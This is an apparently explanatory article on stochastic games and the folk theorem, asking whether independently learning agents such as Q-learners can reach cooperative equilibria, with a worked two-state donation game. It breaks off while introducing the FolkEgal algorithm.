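# Does the folk theorem for stochastic games mean that independently learning agents can find cooperation?

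## What are stochastic games and independently learning agents?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several players who act over many steps in an environment that their actions change. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. Computer scientists often call it a Markov game and use it as the standard setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. A shared fishery is a good example, because each boat's catch earns its owner money this season and affects how many fish anyone can catch next season.

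The folk theorem for stochastic games shows that, under certain conditions, players who care enough about the future can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, often including those of full cooperation. It does not establish whether programs that each learn alone, from their own rewards, would ever reach such an equilibrium. Addressing that question requires exact definitions of the game, its equilibria and the learners.

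### The game

In the formal definition, which Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, give for two players and which extends directly to any number, a stochastic game has six parts:

- a finite set of players
- a finite set of states
- for each player, a finite set of actions
- a transition rule p(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that state s′ comes next when the players take the joint action a (one action each) in state s
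- for each player i, a reward r_i(s, a)
- a discount factor δ, at least 0 and less than 1, which is the weight a player gives to reward one step later

At every step the players observe the state and choose their actions at the same moment. Each collects a reward, and the transition rule determines the next state. Player i tries to maximise the expected value of

r_i(s₀, a₀) + δ r_i(s₁, a₁) + δ² r_i(s₂, a₂) + …

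A patient player has δ near 1. At δ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and at δ = 0.99, about 90% as much. We can also interpret 1 − δ as the probability that the game ends after any given step. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − δ turns it into an average per step. For example, a player who earns 2 at every step has a discounted sum of 2/(1 − δ) and an average of 2.

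A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, the usual setting for a single learning program. With several players but only one state, it is a repeated game, in which the players face the same table of payoffs at every step, whatever they do.

### A social dilemma with two states

Suppose two players can each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a social dilemma when both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection (R > P) but each has a reason to defect. The reason may be greed, because a player gets more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating (T > R), or fear, because a player gets less by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both, with T > R > P > S. The Stag Hunt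 has only fear, and Snowdrift has only greed. Analysts of the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a player cooperates by giving up c so that the other player gains b, with b larger than c. Its payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

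In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study learning agents in a donation game with two states, a good state A and a poor state B. Helping costs the same in both but gives a larger benefit in A. If both players help, the next state is A, and if either defects, it is B. The table shows the whole game for a benefit of b_A = 3 in A, a benefit of b_B = 1 in B and a cost of c = 1. The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

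| Joint action | Payoffs in A (good) | Payoffs in B (poor) | Next state, from A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help (C, C) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | A |
| Only the first helps (C, D) | −1, 3 | −1, 1 | B |
| Only the second helps (D, C) | 3, −1 | 1, −1 | B |
| Neither helps (D, D) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | B |

These transitions are deterministic, but the game still counts as stochastic because a deterministic transition is simply one that occurs with probability 1. This transition rule is one of 64 deterministic rules that Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) count for a symmetric game with two states and two actions in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*.

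State A on its own is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects on a helper gets 3 instead of 2. In state B, the benefit of helping only equals the cost, so two players who help each other earn exactly what they would earn by doing nothing. Kleshnina and colleagues exclude this case from their model by requiring the benefit to exceed the cost in both states. The only reason to help in B is that joint help leads back to A. Helping in B is therefore hard to learn, because the payoff arrives at least one step late and only if the partner helped too.

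### Policies and equilibria

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that maps what an agent observes or remembers to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The most general policies can use the whole history of states and actions, while a Markov policy uses only the current state. The two-state donation game has four Markov policies that do not randomise. Written with the action in state A first, they are (C, C), (C, D), (D, C) and (D, D). A policy such as "help until the partner fails to help once, then never help again" also needs memory.

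How much a policy can remember affects which outcomes are stable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that memoryless policies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for cooperation. The cooperation rate in an experiment therefore depends on the agents' memory and discount factor as well as their learning algorithm. The two-state donation game is less restrictive for memoryless agents because the state carries one bit about the past. It shows whether both players helped at the previous step, but not which of them failed to if they didn't.

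A best response is a policy that earns a player the highest expected return against the other players' policies. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others. In the two-state game, both players always defecting is a Nash equilibrium for every value of δ, because helping a partner who never helps lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the next state is B either way.

Nash equilibrium is a weak standard in games with many steps because it requires policies to be optimal only along the path the players actually follow. A policy in a Nash equilibrium can include a threat that its owner would regret carrying out, as long as nobody provokes it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no player can gain by deviating after any history, including histories that should never occur. This stricter standard is more useful for studying cooperation,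 because cooperation usually depends on what would happen after a defection.

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov policies from which no player gains by deviating, whichever state the game is in. It is also subgame-perfect, because a player gains nothing by considering earlier history if the others respond only to the current state. Ozdaglar and colleagues recount the main existence result, which A. M. Fink proved in 1964. Every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has at least one equilibrium in Markov policies, though the players may have to randomise. The result doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since permanent defection is such an equilibrium in the two-state game.

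An equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes the deviator strictly worse off. For Markov policies, we can check this one state at a time. In every state, including those that play never visits, the prescribed action must have a higher long-run value than every alternative. Permanent defection is strict because defecting is worth exactly 1 more than helping in both states. Strictness matters for learners because they work with estimates. If one action is strictly better than the others, a small error won't change which action looks best, but any error can break a tie.

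### How a single agent learns

An agent that does not know the payoffs or the transition rule has to learn from experience. Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to do so. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and each of its own actions, its current estimate of the long-run discounted reward from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent revises one entry:

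Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the best value the agent currently expects from the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

The agent also needs to try actions that look bad, in case its estimates are wrong. The common method is ε-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all its actions, including that one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value 95% of the time.

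Suppose an agent in the donation game starts in state A with every Q entry at zero, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Both players help, so the reward is 2 and Q(A, C) rises to 0.2. At the next step the agent explores and defects while its partner helps. The reward is 3 and Q(A, D) rises to 0.3, so defection is now the greedy action in A. Defecting also led to the poor state, B, but the estimate does not reflect this drawback yet, because the agent has no experience of B and still values it at zero.

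An agent alone in its environment eventually corrects this sort of early mistake. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the true optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores the values in a table. The learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace, so that the successive rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Programmers often keep α constant, which violates the condition on the squares but speeds up learning.

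A table with four entries is enough for the donation game, but a table does not work when the state is an image on a screen, because the agent would almost never see the same image twice. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimate for each action, so experience in one state also shifts the estimates for similar ones. To keep training steady, the agent usually learns from random samples of its stored past experience and uses a second, slowly updated copy of the network to supply the values for the next state. *MAT-Agent* (2025) describes both techniques as empirical aids that stabilise learning without guaranteeing convergence, and the convergence theorem does not cover such networks even when only one agent is learning. In experiments on social dilemmas, agents of this type have often ended in conflict or exhausted a shared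 resource.

### What changes when the others learn too

An independent learner runs a single-agent algorithm such as Q-learning on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. This approach is popular partly because a central learner that picks everyone's actions has to consider every combination of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that N agents with m actions each have m^N combinations. Independent learners also need no communication, and programmers can reuse single-agent code.

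The difficulty is that this "environment" now includes other agents' policies. Suppose the partner in the donation game helps in state A with probability p. Helping in A then earns the learner 3p − 1 on average and leads back to A with probability p. If the partner is also an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1, and its greedy action is to help, p is 0.95 and helping earns the first agent 1.85. If a single update then switches the partner's greedy action to defection, p drops to 0.05, helping earns −0.85, and the chance of staying in A falls to 5%. Neither the rules of the game nor the first agent's policy has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains it by pointing out that an agent's return can change while its own policy stays fixed.

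The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the transition rule and rewards to stay fixed. With one learner they do, so there is a single correct table of values, and each update moves the estimates towards it on average. With several learners, the correct table for each agent depends on what the others are currently doing, so it changes as they learn. Shrinking the learning rate does not solve this, because the agent then averages over its partners' outdated behaviour. A constant learning rate α lets the agent follow their current behaviour, but its estimates keep reacting to noise. A deep Q-network also trains on a store of past experience, which fills up with encounters with outdated versions of the partner.

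Another, less obvious failure is that what the agent does today affects what its partner learns, and so how the partner will act later. The result of an action then depends on the history of play as well as the current state, so the agent no longer faces a Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán summarizes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exactly right when their policies are frozen and wrong when they are learning.

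None of this proves that independent learning must fail. Researchers have convergence guarantees for special classes of game, and *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) mentions two such classes: two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and Markov potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change policy. Social dilemmas do not, in general, belong to either class.

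Experiments with independent Q-learning have had mixed results. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to collect two items on an 11-by-11 grid, one of which needed both agents to lift it. Independent Q-learners found the optimal joint behaviour faster than a central learner, which had to explore 36 joint actions in each state, while each independent learner had only six actions. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2003 study by Hu and Wellman in which independent Q-learning converged in only 20% of trials of a different grid game. Nash-Q, a method in which each agent also observes the others' rewards and computes an equilibrium at every update, converged in all of them. Neither result transfers directly to a social dilemma. In the first game, for example, neither agent could gain by leaving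 the other to lift the shared item alone.

### Four separate questions

The claim that agents "can cooperate" in a stochastic game may mean any of four things.

Whether a cooperative equilibrium exists depends only on the game and the discount factor δ. The folk theorem addresses this question by comparing the payoffs that joint play can produce with the lowest payoff the other players can force on each player.

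The computational question is how much work it takes to calculate a set of equilibrium policies from the full payoff and transition tables, which independent learners do not have.

The cooperative equilibrium may not be stable under learning. If the agents' Q-values are already close to those of the equilibrium, further updates and random exploration might pull them back towards it or push them away. Even if they stay close, their earnings need not match the equilibrium payoff. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for Q-learning in repeated games. For example, two donation-game agents that prefer to help in either state and explore with ε = 0.1 both help on about 90% of steps and earn about 1.71 per step instead of 2.

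Whether agents reach the equilibrium from an ordinary start, with blank or random Q-values and no hint about where to go, depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends there. A one-state Stag Hunt that Albrecht and colleagues discuss shows that the answer to this question can differ from the answers to the other three. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they split, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stag together is a strict equilibrium, and anyone can find it by looking at the payoff table. But early in training the partner acts more or less at random, and against a random partner stag earns 2 on average while hare earns 2.5. Each agent therefore learns to hunt hare first, and once both have learned it, neither gains by switching to stag alone.

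## What does the folk theorem for stochastic games prove?

Folk theorems got their name because game theorists knew the first ones, for repeated games, before anyone published a proof. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved the version for discounted repeated games, which many later proofs build on. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the theorem to games with a changing state.

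Extending the folk theorem to stochastic games takes work because a deviation can change the state as well as raise the deviator's current payoff, whereas in a repeated game it can only do the latter. In the new state, the other players may have less to threaten or promise. Dutta's conditions ensure that a deviation has no lasting effect on what they can threaten or promise.

### Feasible and minmax payoffs

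A feasible payoff is a vector of average payoffs, one for each player, that some joint play can produce. In a repeated game, the feasible payoffs are the weighted averages of the entries in the payoff table. This is not true when there are several states. Yamamoto (2019), in *Stochastic games with hidden states*, explains that an action with a low payoff today may be worth taking because it leads to a better state tomorrow, so the feasible set has to be computed from whole policies. The set also depends on δ and on the starting state.

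A player's minmax payoff is the least that the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. For player i starting in state s, it is

m_i(δ, s) = min over the others' policies of [ max over player i's policies of i's average payoff ]

No equilibrium can give a player less than this, since the player could switch to a best response and get at least m_i.

In the two-state donation game, each player's minmax payoff is 0 in both states and at every δ. A player who always defects earns at least 0 at every step, and no player can earn more than 0 against a partner who always defects.

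The corners of the long-run feasible set are three average payoffs and their mirror images. If both players help forever, they average (2, 2). Player 1 can also exploit player 2 by helping in B and defecting in A while player 2 always helps. Play in B then pays (0, 0) and leads to A, and play in A pays (3, −1) and leads back to B, so the average is (1.5, −0.5). If player 1 defects and player 2 helps at every step, the game stays in B and pays (1, −1).

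Neither player would accept less than 0, so only part of that set matters. What remains is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1.6, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1.6). The corner at (1.6, 0) comes from a cycle of five steps that starts in B:

| Step | State | Joint action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Both help | 0, 0 |
| 2 | A | Only player 2 helps | 3, −1 |
| 3 | B | Both help | 0, 0 |
| 4 | A | Both help | 2, 2 |
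| 5 | A | Only player 2 helps | 3, −1 |

Player 1 collects 8 over the five steps and player 2 collects nothing.

### The statement and its conditions

Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, sets out the three conditions that Dutta used:

- **Feasible payoffs.** As δ approaches 1, the feasible set (including payoffs that players reach by randomising together) approaches the same set V from every starting state.
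- **Minmax payoffs.** As δ approaches 1, each player's minmax payoff approaches the same number m_i from every starting state.
- **Dimension.** V has as many dimensions as there are players.

Suppose that a game with finitely many states and actions meets these conditions, that everyone sees the state and all past actions, and that the players can condition their actions on a public random draw such as a coin toss. Then for any payoff vector v in the interior of V that gives every player i more than m_i, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above the threshold and every starting state, some subgame-perfect equilibrium has average payoff v. Yamamoto states the result in this form, which includes Dutta's theorem as a special case. Equilibria can at least approximate a vector on the edge of V, such as (2, 2) in the donation game, because there are interior vectors arbitrarily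 close to it.

The threshold may depend on v, so a δ that is high enough for one payoff vector may be too low for another. The equilibrium policies may also depend on δ, so players may need different ones if their patience changes, even if the target payoff vector stays the same. For games with one state, *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) constructs policies that do not require knowledge of the exact discount factors.

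In a finite game, the feasible sets and minmax payoffs always converge as δ approaches 1. The first two conditions are demanding because they require the limits to be the same from every state. If they are, a deviator who changes tomorrow's state does not much change what the other players can threaten or promise over the long run.

The condition on feasible payoffs holds if the states *communicate*, meaning that the players can jointly move the game from any state to any other, perhaps over many steps and with some luck. This is because patient players care little about how long it takes to reach the state they want. Communicating states are not enough for the condition on minmax payoffs, because the punished player isn't trying to help the others move the game. For example, player 1 alone might be able to keep the game in the good state and earn at least 1 per step there, while player 2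 alone might be able to keep it in the poor state, where player 1 earns nothing. Player 1's minmax payoff would then be at least 1 from the good state and 0 from the poor one, even if the two players together could move freely between them.

The donation game meets all three conditions. The game moves from A to B after any defection and from B to A when both players help, so the states communicate. The minmax payoff is 0 from both states, and the quadrilateral is two-dimensional.

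The theorem also needs an open-ended game, because a known last step can rule out cooperation. If both players know which step is last, they both defect there in every state. When this makes the state irrelevant at the step before, they defect there too, and so on back to the start. In some stochastic games, the state still matters near the end. Marlats gives an example with three states, each a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is an equilibrium for most of a long finite game. Mutual defection has a payoff of 2 in one state and −2 in another, so the players can still punish defection near the end through the states they move to next. Marlats also constructs a game that meets Dutta's conditions and has several one-shot equilibria in each state. In that game, the payoff vector (4, 2.5) is feasible and above minmax, but no finite horizon supports any payoff vector close to it.

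### How the proof works

The proof constructs an equilibrium in which players punish whoever deviates, then reward whoever carried out the punishment. This outline comes from repeated games, and *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* uses it too. The version here is Yamamoto's, for two players, with fixed-length punishments as in Dutta's proof.

Let v be the target payoff vector. We also need two more payoff vectors, w¹ for use after player 1 deviates and w² for use after player 2 deviates. Both must lie inside the feasible set and above minmax. Player 1 must get less from w¹ than from either v or w², and player 2 must get less from w² than from either v or w¹. In the donation game, v = (1.5, 1.5), w¹ = (0.5, 1) and w² = (1, 0.5) meet these conditions. The dimension condition guarantees that such vectors exist. If the feasible set were a line along which both players' payoffs rose and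 fell together, punishing one player would always punish the other equally.

The policies then go through up to three phases:

1. The players follow a joint plan with average payoff v for as long as nobody deviates.
2. If player i deviates, the other player holds i to the minmax payoff for N steps, and i responds as well as possible.
3. After those N steps, both players switch to a plan with average payoff wⁱ and stay with it.

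If player i deviates again in phase 3, phase 2 starts over. If the other player fails to carry out a punishment or deviates in phase 3, that player is punished instead.

Now check whether anyone gains by deviating. A player in phase 1 would swap a long-run average of v_i for the lower wⁱ_i, which a patient player won't do for a single better step. A player who is supposed to punish may lose money while doing so, but refusing means ending up with the worse of the two punishment vectors. The tightest case is a player who deviates in phase 3 and so gets the same wⁱ_i again after another N steps of punishment. If payoffs at each step lie between −g and g, the deviation gains at most 2g at once and costs about wⁱ_i − m_i at each of the N steps. So N has to satisfy roughly

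N (wⁱ_i − m_i) > 2g

with some slack, because the average wⁱ_i may come from a mixture of good and bad steps. In the donation game the immediate gain is smaller than this general bound. A player who defects instead of helping gets exactly 1 more at that step, in either state and whatever the partner does. With the numbers above, the deviator loses about 0.5 per step of punishment, so N must be somewhat larger than 2.

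The proof fixes N first and then raises δ towards 1. The opposite order would not work, because with δ fixed, δ^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, and a reward that comes after the punishment becomes worth almost nothing to the player who has to carry out the punishment.

The first of three complications is that the minmax payoff is defined for an endless game, while the punishment ends after N steps. With finitely many visible states, this difference matters little, because the average payoff over a long enough punishment is close to the minmax payoff. Yamamoto also allows hidden states, such as a fish stock that the fishers cannot count, and there the approximation can fail. He therefore lets a public random draw decide at each step whether the current stretch of punishment continues, with probability p. Such a stretch has the same value as an endless game with discount factor pδ.

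A second complication is that holding a player to the minmax payoff can require the punisher to randomise. The punisher will randomise as instructed only if all the actions involved are equally good for them, so the proof slightly adjusts the punisher's later reward, depending on which actions came up, to make the actions equally good. The adjustment is proportional to 1 − δ, so it shrinks towards zero as players become more patient.

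The third concerns a shortcut for repeated games with two players. Fudenberg and Maskin could have both players hold each other to minmax for a while after any deviation, with no separate rewards, as long as the minmax policies did not randomise. Yamamoto notes that this does not work in general for stochastic games, because the payoff from mutual punishment can depend on the state in which it starts, and a player may have a lot to gain by deviating from the punishment.

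The donation game allows a simpler punishment. Permanent defection is an equilibrium and gives both players their minmax payoff of 0, so the players can follow any plan and agree to defect forever after the first deviation. A deviator earns at most 3 once and nothing afterwards, which is an average of at most 3(1 − δ), or 0.03 at δ = 0.99. A plan backed by this threat is an equilibrium if, at every stage, both players expect a higher average than that from continuing. If the players are patient enough, such plans can achieve every point of the quadrilateral at which both payoffs are positive, including (2, 2).

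### Three equilibria of the donation game

Some equilibria of the donation game need no memory beyond the state. Three of its four Markov policies that do not randomise form an equilibrium when both players use them, each from a different level of patience:

| Both players' policy | Strict equilibrium when | Average payoff from A | Average payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | δ takes any value | 0 | 0 |
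| Help in A, defect in B | δ > 1/3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always help | δ > 1/2 | 2 | 2δ |

Suppose both players follow "help in A, defect in B". A player who defects in A earns 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. The game then moves to B, where both players defect forever, so the defector gets 2 less at every later step. Discounted to the present, this loss is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 1 when 2δ > 1 − δ, or δ > 1/3. In B, helping alone lowers a player's payoff by 1 and changes nothing else, so neither player wants to deviate there at any δ.

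If both players always help, a defection affects only the next step's payoff. A player who defects in A gains 1, but the game moves to B, where both help and receive 0 instead of 2 before returning to A. That loss of 2 comes one step later, so it is worth 2δ today. A player who defects in B earns 1 instead of 0 but delays the return to A by one step, which also loses 2δ. In both states, defecting leaves the player worse off if δ > 1/2.

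The remaining policy, defecting in A and helping in B, is never an equilibrium, because both players earn 0 forever under it and either could get 1 by defecting in B.

If state A were the whole game, always helping would not be an equilibrium at any δ, because a defector would face no consequences. In the two-state game, the environment punishes defection, so the players only have to keep helping. They need more patience than they would with permanent retaliation because the punishment is so short.

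The two cooperative policies give the same payoff when the game starts in A. From B, one gives an average payoff of 2δ and the other gives 0, however patient the players are. This does not contradict Dutta's first condition, which concerns the payoffs players could achieve from each state, not those they get in a particular equilibrium.

### Irreducibility and imperfect observation

Many later papers replace Dutta's conditions on payoffs with a condition on the transition rule. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, call a game *irreducible despite player i* if every state can be reached from every other along a path where the other players can give each step a positive probability, whatever player i does. The game is *irreducible* if this holds for every player. No single player can then block access to any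 state. The other players can ensure that today's state has little effect on the distant future, and the feasible set and the minmax payoffs no longer depend on the starting state.

The donation game is not irreducible, because it moves from B to A only if both players help, so either player can keep it in B by defecting. It still meets Dutta's conditions because a player gains nothing by keeping the game in B and gets no new way to hurt their partner, who can already be held to a payoff of 0 from either state. Irreducibility is a sufficient condition that is often easy to check, but a game that fails it may still satisfy the folk theorem.

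Whether a game is irreducible also depends on how it is written down. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that irreducibility fails if the state includes a record of the last joint action, since a player can always avoid a particular action and so keep the game out of every state that records it. The same game may be irreducible if the actions are treated as public signals instead.

So far each player has seen what the others did, but Fudenberg and Yamamoto's paper is mainly about games in which players see only the state and a public signal related to their actions, as when firms observe a market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a rival has cheated, or that demand was weak. Players can base rewards and punishments only on the signal, so it must be informative enough. Fudenberg and Yamamoto use two "full rank" conditions. Along suitable paths between states, a player's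 different actions must produce statistically distinguishable signal distributions, and for each pair of players there must be some behaviour under which a deviation by one looks different from a deviation by the other.

The proof builds on self-generation, a technique for repeated games, instead of spelling out punishments. Self-generation splits an equilibrium payoff into today's payoff and a promised payoff from tomorrow on. In a repeated game, tomorrow's game is the same as today's, so the promised payoff can come from the same set of equilibrium payoffs, but in a stochastic game tomorrow's state may be different and have a different set.

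*Return generation* avoids the problem by waiting until the state returns to its current value. A set W of payoff vectors is return-generating for a state s if the players can achieve each vector in W by using some policies until the game next returns to s, and then receiving a payoff vector in W from that point on. This later vector depends on the public history and is chosen so that nobody gains by deviating before the return. Fudenberg and Yamamoto prove that every vector in a bounded return-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. For the folk theorem, they let the players use Markov policies until the return and then reward or penalise them according to the signals in between. Irreducibility guarantees that the game is likely enough to return to s soon enough for this to work.

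Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, reached a similar folk theorem by looking ahead over blocks of fixed length. Their requirements on the signals are weaker because players can also draw inferences from the next state. They also give a method for calculating the limiting set of equilibrium payoffs when the folk theorem fails, provided this set does not depend on the starting state and has a non-empty interior.

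One of their examples has no signals, so neither player sees what the other does. It has two players and two states, and player 1 acts only in state 1 and player 2 only in state 2. The active player chooses between a selfish action, which gives both players 1, and a generous action, which gives the active player 0 and the other player 3. If both are always generous and the game spends half its time in each state, they average 1.5 each instead of 1. Suppose the selfish action keeps the game in the same state with probability 0.1 and the generous action does so with probability 0.9. How long the game stays in each state is then statistical evidence of how the active player behaves, and this is enough to make (1.5, 1.5) a limit of equilibrium payoffs. If both actions have the same effect on the state, there is no such evidence, and the only equilibrium payoff is (1, 1).

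### When changes are irreversible

Fudenberg and Yamamoto observe that any one-shot game is the first step of a two-state stochastic game whose other state is absorbing, meaning that the game never leaves it. For example, a prisoner's dilemma could move after one step, whatever the players did, to a state where everyone earns 0 forever. Each player then defects in the first step at every δ, because no later reward or punishment is possible. Dutta's dimension condition fails here, since the first step loses weight as δ approaches 1 and all average payoffs approach (0, 0).

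Irreversible change can cause stranger failures. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, construct a game in which player 1 first chooses whether to stop or continue. Stopping gives payoffs of (1/2, 0) at every step forever. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop, which gives (0, 1/2) forever, or continue to a third state. There the players can coordinate on (1, 0) for as long as they like, then move to an absorbing state that gives (0, 1) forever. If they fail to coordinate, both get −1 forever.

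Going on only makes sense for player 1 if the third state is worth at least 1/2, and the same is true for player 2. The payoffs there never add up to more than 1, so each must get exactly 1/2. The only way to achieve this is to play (1, 0) for some whole number of steps N and then switch, with the discounting splitting the total evenly. That requires

δ^N = 1/2

For most values of δ no whole number works, and player 1 stops immediately. So (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium payoff at δ ≈ 0.933, where N = 10, and at δ ≈ 0.939, where N = 11, but at no value between them. This pattern continues as δ approaches 1, so there is no level of patience above which the equal split is always an equilibrium payoff.

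In a game without absorbing states, the players could alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and correct any imbalance later, but here they can switch only once. Renault and Ziliotto acknowledge that the example fails if the players have access to a device that sends them correlated signals as the game goes on. But they argue that irreversible actions deserve study because they are common in investment and in extracting exhaustible resources.

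Players can sometimes sustain cooperation even when a change of state is irreversible. Suppose state B in the donation game were absorbing and paid nothing, like a fishery that never recovers. Helping in A would still be an equilibrium for δ > 1/3, by the same calculation, because "help in A, defect in B" already treats B as permanent. But players who started in B could not cooperate, so the theorem's conclusion that the starting state makes no difference would no longer hold.

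### More patience or shorter steps

The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities per step stay fixed as δ approaches 1. Hörner and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the limit as players acting more and more often. Players do discount very little between steps if a step lasts a second instead of a day, but shorter steps also change the transition probabilities. A fish stock that takes ten years to recover still takes ten years if the boats make decisions every hour, so recovery takes more steps.

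*A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) analyses this other limit, in which steps get shorter while the discount rate and the rate at which the state changes stay fixed per unit of time. The per-step δ approaches 1, but the time the players expect to spend in the current state keeps its weight in their payoffs, so the set of equilibrium payoffs typically depends on the starting state even in the limit.

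Suppose the players in a version of the donation game with short steps discount the future at 10% a year, and joint help in state B restores state A after ten years on average. If both always help, their discounted average payoff is 2 when they start in A but only 1 when they start in B. Shortening the steps further does not close this gap. In Dutta's limit, the players become more patient while the steps stay the same length, and both averages approach 2.

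Pęski and Wiseman still obtain a folk theorem, but they replace V with a separate set of payoffs for each state. A state's set contains the payoffs that the players can generate by acting in that state and then, once the state changes, receiving a payoff from the new state's set. Each player's payoff must also exceed the lowest payoff that the others could impose on that player in that state, given what is available after the next change. The result does not rely on the starting state losing its influence, so it does not need irreducibility and allows several absorbing states, as in a market that the first firm to make a breakthrough captures permanently.

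This limit may be the more relevant one for software that makes decisions quickly in a slow environment. A program that acts a thousand times a day can have a δ very close to 1 and still discount heavily over the time the environment takes to respond.

### Which equilibrium?

The folk theorem proves that a great many equilibria exist. In the donation game, it supports payoffs near (0, 0) as much as payoffs near (2, 2).

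For example, suppose the game starts in B and the players agree to help for two steps, defect for eighteen, and repeat, and to defect forever if either deviates. Each player earns 2 every twenty steps, a long-run average of 0.1. Deviating is most tempting at the second step, when a player can take 3 instead of 2 but loses the earnings from all future cycles. Following the agreement is better when 3δ²⁰ > 1, or δ is above about 0.947. So at δ = 0.95, two players may miss out on 95% of what they could earn, and neither can do better by changing policy alone.

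Unequal agreements can also be equilibria. Suppose both players help in B and then in A, then player 1 defects while player 2 helps, and the cycle repeats. Player 1 averages 5/3 and player 2 averages 1/3. With permanent defection as the threat, this is an equilibrium for δ above about 0.85. Player 2 would prefer (2, 2) but cannot get it by refusing to help when player 1 defects, because that refusal triggers permanent defection.

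Greater patience (a higher δ) makes more plans stable without making the bad ones unstable. All three equilibria in the table above, including permanent defection, are strict at every δ above 1/2. The theorem gives no reason for patient agents to end up at one equilibrium rather than another, so an argument that they will cooperate must provide that reason separately.

The theorem also doesn't cover how players arrive at their policies. In the proof, someone who knows the payoffs, the transition rule and δ picks a target, works out the minmax policies and the punishment vectors, and sets N. All the players then follow the resulting plan from the first step and always agree on which phase they are in. Nobody experiments, makes a mistake or revises an estimate. If two independent Q-learners start the donation game with every table entry at zero and no knowledge of each other's rewards, the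 theorem doesn't give the probability that they will reach (2, 2) or how long that might take.

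## Can a cooperative equilibrium be computed when the game is known?

Suppose a planner has the complete payoff and transition tables and writes a policy for every player, so no player has to learn. By the folk theorem, cooperative equilibria exist if the players are patient enough. Whether a computer can find one in a reasonable time depends mostly on the number of players and what history their policies can use.

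A reasonable time usually means polynomial time, in which the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. Trying every combination of policies takes longer than that, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions per state, a player in a game with S states has 2^S Markov policies that do not randomise, which is 4 in the donation game but over a million when S = 20.

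### Two players

In 2005, Littman and Stone gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium in two-player repeated games. Following the folk theorem, the algorithm finds each player's minmax payoff, picks a plan that gives both players more, and adds threats that enforce it. The minmax payoffs are easy to calculate with two players because each comes from a zero-sum game in which one player tries only to keep the other's payoff down.

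Their algorithm takes the payoff table as its input. A stochastic game written as a single table would need a row for every policy, which would make the table far too large. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, avoid writing it out. In their setting, the players repeat the same stochastic game in rounds. Every round begins in the same state and continues after each step with probability δ. A player's payoff from a round is their total reward in that round, and each player maximises their average payoff over infinitely many rounds.

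Of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows, the algorithm looks for one at the *egalitarian point*. Call the amount by which a player's payoff exceeds that player's minmax payoff the player's advantage. The egalitarian point is the feasible payoff vector at which the smaller of the two advantages is as large as possible. The algorithm, FolkEgal, finds it as follows:

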